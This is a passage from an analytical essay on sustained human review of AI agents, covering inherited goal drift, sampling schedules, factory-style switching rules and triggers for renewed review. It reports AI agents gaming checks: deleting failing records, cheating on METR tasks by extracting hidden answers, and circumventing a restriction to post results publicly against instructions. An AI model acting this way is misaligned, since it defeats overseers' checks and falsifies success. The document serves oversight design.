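Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

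If this carries over to ordinary work, replacing an agent's model may not end its bad habits. Suppose the invented company's agent has spent a month deleting failing records, and the company installs a better model that reads the old notes before it starts. The new model may keep deleting records, even though it wouldn't have done so with an empty memory. The same might happen when an agent reads code containing its predecessors' shortcuts, but the trading experiment doesn't test this.

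Drift also doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift in long conversations settled at a stable level, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered that level. If drift settles early, reviewers who read past that point should have a fair idea of what the later changes look like, as long as the tasks stay the same.

### New models and new tools

Updating an agent's model can change how often the agent takes shortcuts. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share a design and initial training but differ in later training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error with rewards for success, took shortcuts in 13.9 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples. Thaman notes that the models' later training also differed in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

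If a company switched from the first model to the second, an agent that had taken six shortcuts in 1,000 changes might take 139 in the next 1,000. Reviewers who had found no shortcuts in hundreds of the old model's changes would have no warning of this increase. However, Thaman did not study a real update, and an update can also reduce shortcuts. The experiment shows how large the effect could be, but the idea that routine updates are a common cause of late shortcuts remains a conjecture.

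New tools, including those the agent writes for itself, can also cause problems. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could help to identify patients. A reviewer might have been right to approve the tool for customer data.

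The researchers also gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be dangerous in the second. On average across eight models, the agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely. These failures are errors rather than shortcuts, but early review misses them in the same way, because the harm appears only when the agent reuses the tool.

### Late onset and late discovery

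When reviewers find a shortcut in an agent's third month, the agent may have only just started taking it, which means that something changed after the early review (*late onset*). Or the agent may have been taking it since the first week, which means that the early review missed it (*late discovery*).

A rising count of shortcuts doesn't by itself show that the agent became more prone to them over time. In the earlier calculation, shortcuts rose from 2 to 60 in every 10,000 changes because the company gave the agent more hard tasks, up from 100 to 3,000. The agent took shortcuts in 2% of hard tasks throughout.

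METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how shortcuts can distort a measure of success. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

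| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. When it left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which suggests that the model cheated often on long work. But METR doesn't report cheating by task length. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

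If a company measures an agent only by how many tasks pass their checks, it counts cheating as success. It might conclude that the agent can handle work that would take a person weeks, when the limit is a day or two if cheating is excluded. The company would then give the agent longer tasks, where it may be more likely to cheat, and the pass rate could stay high. This would start as late discovery, because the agent was already taking shortcuts when the company decided to trust it.

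OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed but that appeared when staff began using a model designed to work for long periods. For example, OpenAI told the model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, an internal chat service. The experiment's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction that should have stopped it, then submitted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

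OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An agent could follow the rule "never delete a customer" for the first hour and break it in the tenth, so a short test would miss the problem. This can happen late in any run, regardless of which week the run takes place. OpenAI doesn't report how often its models forgot instructions.

It also warns that each action can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. The invented company's agent might move the failing records to a table called "pending" in the first week, which seems tidy. In the second week, it excludes that table from the nightly check because everyone knows those records are incomplete. In the fourth week, it deletes old entries from "pending" as routine maintenance. Three different reviewers could each reasonably approve one of these changes, and the agent would still have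 deleted every failing record. A reviewer in the first week could not have found the whole shortcut because the agent had not finished it.

Shortcuts can also be discovered late because their effects are delayed. If the agent deletes the record of a customer who orders once a year, nobody may notice for 11 months. The agent took the shortcut on the first day, and a reviewer who opened that diff could have questioned it then. The earlier examples of the late fee and the forgotten monthly report show how such delays arise, but we can only guess how often they hide shortcuts in real companies.

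### What early review does find

Early review works well for faults that are common from the start. If 2 percent of the invented company's code changes are faulty, reviewers who read 300 changes and catch 60 percent of the faults in them have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. Starting the review later would only let more faults through.

Some kinds of damage also accumulate more slowly over time. In the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, GPT 5.4 lost 28.5 points in the first 20 interactions. It lost about 12 more in the next 80, if its score after 100 was only just below 60. A reviewer who checked the first 20 would have seen most of the damage and would probably have expected more to follow than did.

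Early review also partly succeeded at OpenAI. The company found the problems during limited internal use, paused access and restored it only after adding safeguards. It then reported no serious circumvention of those safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. That is encouraging, but it is another clean early period, so it supports confidence in later use only if the same five premises hold.

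Reviewing easy tasks can also reveal that a model takes shortcuts. Of Thaman's 13 models, 11 took at least some shortcuts on the standard tasks. The lowest rate among those 11 was 0.6 percent, and at that rate a reviewer who reads 500 attempts has a 95 percent chance of encountering a shortcut. Reviewers who read that many and could recognise a shortcut would probably have had a reason to distrust each of the 11 before giving it harder work. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, so they would have been the easiest to trust with the hard tasks, but both took shortcuts there.

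## How long to keep reviewing and when to start again

The invented company could read its new agent's changes closely for ten weeks and then stop, read a few random changes every week for as long as the agent runs, or read more after bad results and less after good ones. Suppose it applies each schedule to the 9,000 weekly record corrections, and at some point the fault rate jumps from 0.1 to 5 percent. The last two columns show the chance that reviewers who detect 60 percent of faults catch at least one in the first week after the jump.

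| Schedule | Readings in a clean 50-week year | Jump in week 3 | Jump in week 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: 300 a week for ten weeks, then none | 3,000 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| Constant: 60 a week | 3,000 | 84% | 84% |
| Responsive: 60 a week, falling to 24 after ten clean weeks | 1,560 | 84% | 52% |

The trial is the best schedule for catching an early jump, but it doesn't help catch a late one. It also takes all the reviewers' time for ten weeks, leaving nobody to read the deletions. The responsive schedule needs about half as many readings as the other two, and reviewers would still notice the late jump in about two weeks on average.

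### Switching rules from factory inspection

Factories have used responsive schedules for decades. The US military developed its sampling procedures during the Second World War, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted them with minor changes in 1974, according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*. An inspector draws a random sample from each batch and passes the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. Inspection starts at a normal level, and the results then move it up or down. These are the rules in the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989):

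| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive batches pass with few enough defects in their samples, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails or gives a borderline result, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
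| Tightened to stopped | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |

The ISO version is similar, but it requires a score of at least 30 points to move to reduced inspection, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. Under the 1989 rules, a supplier needs ten passes to earn reduced inspection and can lose it after one failure. The standard lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things it can cover, so it could plausibly be applied to a customer database.

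Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company's reviewers read 60 record corrections a week at the normal level, 24 at the reduced level and 120 at the tightened level. A week's batch fails if they find any fault, so they can tighten inspection only by reading more.

At the start of the following ten weeks, the agent has passed nine weeks in a row. A new model takes over at the start of week 3 and misreads a standing instruction, which raises the fault rate to 5 percent. The company finds and corrects the cause at the end of week 5.

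| Week | Level | Readings | Average faults in batch | Faults found | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 60 | 9 | 0 | Pass, the tenth in a row | Reduced |
| 2 | Reduced | 24 | 9 | 0 | Pass | Reduced |
| 3 | Reduced | 24 | 450 | 1 | Fail | Normal |
| 4 | Normal | 60 | 450 | 2 | Fail | Normal |
| 5 | Normal | 60 | 450 | 1 | Fail | Tightened |
| 6 | Tightened | 120 | 9 | 0 | Pass | Tightened |
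| 7 | Tightened | 120 | 9 | 0 | Pass | Tightened |
| 8 | Tightened | 120 | 9 | 0 | Pass | Tightened |
| 9 | Tightened | 120 | 9 | 0 | Pass | Tightened |
| 10 | Tightened | 120 | 9 | 0 | Pass, the fifth in a row | Normal |

The reviewers were a little lucky to catch a fault in week 3, since 24 readings gave them only a 52 percent chance. Even so, the three bad weeks produced about 1,350 faulty records. After the first failure, the rules required only a return to normal inspection. They don't require anyone to correct the cause until inspection stops. If nobody had looked for the cause, the agent could have continued until at least the end of week 10 and produced about 3,600 faulty records. A later standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, doesn't allow a return to normal inspection until somebody has corrected the cause. The company should go further and start looking for the cause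 after the first failure.

The rules also depend on production staying the same. The 1989 standard calls for each batch to come from "essentially the same conditions", and ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) applies the rules separately to each producer and production process. It seems reasonable to count a new model as a new process. The company would then have returned to normal inspection at the start of week 3, with an 84 percent chance of catching a fault that week.

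Switching rules can't help with a shortcut that reviewers don't recognise. An agent that takes such a shortcut in every batch will keep passing review and will qualify for reduced inspection after ten weeks.

The 2026 edition also introduces *skip-lot inspection*, in which inspectors skip randomly chosen batches once quality has been consistently good. This is probably a poor fit for agents. If the company read 60 corrections in one random week out of four, it would take 4.8 weeks on average to catch a fault after the jump to 5 percent. Reading 15 every week would take the same total reading time and catch a fault in 2.7 weeks on average. Skipping a batch may save a factory the work of unpacking it, but diffs don't need similar preparation.

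### Meta's 60-day record check

Meta's RADAR keeps a separate record for each runbook, the prepared prompt behind one kind of automated change. To merge changes without human review, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and have low rates of reverts and human rejections. It also needs a minimum number of merged changes, so three good ones aren't enough. Adams and colleagues point out that if two runbooks made identical edits, Meta would still block the one with a history of reverts.

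The window moves forward each day, so this check is continuous, and one incident is enough to fail it. But it reacts only to faults that somebody has noticed, and the 60-day revert rate changes slowly. Suppose a runbook merges 2,000 changes a day, the most Meta allows, and people revert 0.1 percent of them. If that share jumps to 5 percent, people will revert 700 changes in the next week, but the 60-day rate will still be below 0.7 percent. Meta doesn't publish the rate at which it would block the runbook.

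The rejection rate may also become less informative after approval. People can still reject a change during the delay before it merges, but if few people check, the rate will stay low even when the runbook makes bad changes. A runbook with a good record can also get a higher daily limit, so a change in its behavior would affect more code.

None of the listed criteria covers the model that follows the runbook, so a runbook could keep its clean record after a model update even though the new model had no part in that record. Each change would still get a risk score and an automated review, so the record is only one of several defences.

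### Wikipedia's approval of bots

Wikipedia has long let programs, called bots, edit its articles. Its bot policy requires each bot to have approval and its own account, and a group of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, supervises the bots. Bots, whether on trial or approved, should edit slowly enough for people to review their changes.

Wikipedia volunteers have argued about how long a bot's trial should last. On the talk page *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, one proposed a longer trial for both new bots and new tasks, during which anyone could raise problems. The proposer saw no reason for exemptions, since even bots that only link articles across languages can go wrong. A revision described on the talk page *Bot policy/Archive 22* set the extended trial at about a month. Each trial edit would link to the approval request so that readers could find out who was testing what. The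 revision also added a section on re-examining approvals.

A one-month trial would miss a fault that appears only at the end of the year, or one the operator introduces later by changing the program. Re-examination can correct this, but only if somebody notices the fault and complains. Wikipedia has an advantage because its edits are public and many readers check the articles they care about. The invented company's customers can't see its database, so the company can't count on them to complain. An agent's behavior can also change through its own notes, whereas an ordinary bot behaves the same way until somebody edits its program.

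The company could still copy the practice of giving each agent its own account. It could then list everything an agent had changed, which Honeycomb could not reliably do from its version history.

### Events that should restart close review

Some events make earlier results a poor guide to what the agent will do next, so a company can start reviewing again after one of them without waiting for a sample to fail.

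| Event | Why close review should restart |
|---|---|
| New model | It may read old instructions differently or take shortcuts that its predecessor didn't |
| New tool | A tool that is safe for one kind of data may be unsafe for another |
| New permission | The agent may be able to alter records, or checks on its own work, that it couldn't reach before |
| New data source | The data may have unfamiliar formats, such as postcodes that start with a zero |
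| New instruction | One mistake can affect thousands of records |
| New kind of task | The clean record covers different and perhaps easier work |
| An aggregate measure moves | Something has changed, even if nobody knows what |

After an event, reviewers can usually confine the extra reading to changes that the event could affect. Restarting everything each time would take too long. A burst of 300 readings takes the company's reviewers a week, so two events a month would occupy them about half the time. If the agent gains permission to edit payroll records, they should read every payroll edit for a while, but postcode edits need no extra reading. A new model can affect every kind of change, so all of them should go back to normal inspection or above. Readings from before the event should no longer count towards a clean record for the affected changes.

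An alarm on a cumulative-sum chart may be false, so the company can start by reading the instructions and the largest changes from the days before the alarm, and widen the search if the measure stays away from its expected level.

All of this requires the company to know that an event has happened. It should store the model version, tools, permissions and instruction with every change, and ask its supplier to announce updates. An agent can also learn a bad habit from its own notes without anyone being notified, which is one reason to keep reviewing a random sample of changes even when nothing seems to have happened.

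### Searching earlier changes for the same shortcut

When reviewers find that an agent has used a shortcut, they should search for the same shortcut in changes they have already accepted. The change they caught had passed its automatic check, so earlier changes with the same shortcut would have passed too, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. An agent that has found a shortcut also tends to use it again, as in the Wordle experiment.

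Suppose that in week 12 a reviewer finds that the agent has filled in a missing postcode with the company's own office postcode. By then the agent has made 108,000 record corrections, and a database query finds 240 that entered the office postcode. Some may be right, because customers could have offices in the same building. Reviewers check a random 60 against the customers' letters and find no support for 57 of them, or 95 percent, which suggests that about 228 of the 240 were shortcuts.

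The agent may also have used other invented postcodes that the query can't find. If the reviewers read 300 of the remaining 107,760 corrections and find nothing wrong, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 1 percent, or about 1,080 more shortcuts. If the true rate were that high, the estimate from the query would be much too low.

A better search covers only the corrections that cleared a failure in the nightly check. The agent entered false postcodes to clear such failures, so any other shortcuts of this kind must be among those corrections. Suppose there are 6,000 of them, including the 240. If reviewers read a random 300 of the other 5,760 and find no shortcuts, the upper limit is about 58 more shortcuts, provided that the reviewers recognise every unsupported postcode. They will probably recognise most of them, since they now know to check the letters.

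The company should check the dates of the 240 corrections as well. If the corrections begin in week 7, when the agent got a new tool, the company should look at the tool first. If they go back to week 1, the early review missed them, and the company should give much less weight to its earlier clean results. It should also search the work of any other agent that shares the same instruction or notes.

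### How supervision changes with experience

People may gradually change how they review an agent's work even when the official schedule stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent.

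Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions.

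This is good evidence that people supervise differently as they gain experience, but it doesn't show whether they catch more faults. A user who is asked to approve each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so newcomers may not have changed the setting. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

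Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may therefore have been right to intervene less. But Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, and it could have counted a shortcut as a success.

People supervised agents less on more complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It advises against rules that would require people to approve every action. Such rules would also make its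 own products less convenient to use.

The invented company should have a program draw each week's random sample and record whether anyone read it. Otherwise, a busy reviewer who has come to trust the agent can let the sample shrink without anyone deciding it should.

### What a long clean record should earn

Permanent sampling looks wasteful when nothing goes wrong. Reviewing 60 record corrections a week takes ten hours, or 520 hours a year, and catches about two wrong records a year at a fault rate of 0.1 percent. A manager could reasonably argue for pausing inspection after an agent has had a year of clean results.

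The manager is partly right. Fifty weeks of review produced 3,000 readings and no faults. If reviewers catch 60 percent of faults, that puts the upper limit on the fault rate at about 0.17 percent, and another year of the same would only halve it. But the record doesn't rule out a change in the agent's conduct. The company has only 50 weekly observations of that, so by the rule of three the chance of such a change could still be as high as 6 percent a week.

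Suppose the agent's fault rate jumps to 5 percent once every ten years, and without sampling nobody would notice for 26 weeks. That would cost about 11,500 units, or 1,150 a year on average. If the first fault that reviewers catch leads them to the cause, the schedules compare as follows:

| Readings a week | Hours a year | Average wait after a jump | Average loss averted a year | Loss averted per hour |
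|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 520 | 1.2 weeks | 1,094 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 130 | 2.7 weeks | 1,026 | 7.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 26 weeks | 0 | |

Fifteen readings a week give about 94 percent of the benefit for a quarter of the time. A clean record can justify a large cut in reading, but cutting the last 15 as well would remove nearly all the protection. The exact numbers depend on how often jumps happen, which nobody knows, and on how large they are. At 15 readings a week, a reviewer would usually take months to notice a jump to 0.5 percent.

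For the record corrections, a reasonable condition for cutting to 15 would be 600 clean random readings, which take ten weeks at the normal rate. The readings should cover many instructions and come from a period with none of the events listed above. Reviewers should also have caught most of a recent set of planted faults, since a clean record may only mean that they have stopped noticing faults. The company should have tested that it can undo these corrections, and it should have an aggregate check on data the agent can't alter.

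Changes to code and business rules are unlikely to produce a clean record. With a fault rate of 2 percent, reviewers who read 140 changes a week will catch one or two faults in an average week. The company could review fewer changes of a narrower kind, such as edits to the wording on a page, if that kind has its own clean record. It should keep reviewing changes to rules that set prices or fees, because a single fault can affect thousands of invoices.

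For deletions, the record needed to end review depends on the backup. Using the earlier figures, requiring approval for a deletion with no usable backup is worth the one-unit loss from waiting unless the fault rate is below about 0.17 percent. Reviewers would need 3,000 clean readings to show a rate that low, or 30 weeks at 100 a week, and a new model in week 29 would restart the count. If a backup recovers 95 percent of the loss, the threshold rises to 3.3 percent and 150 clean readings are enough. The agent in the example would not qualify with or without a backup, because 10 percent of its deletions are faulty.

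Changes that expose sensitive data should always require approval, however long an agent has worked without errors, because disclosure can't be undone. Requiring approval for every irreversible action may take less work than expected. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions on its public API were irreversible, which would mean one approval request for every 125 actions. But Claude classified those actions from limited context, so a company should count its own irreversible actions before relying on the figure.
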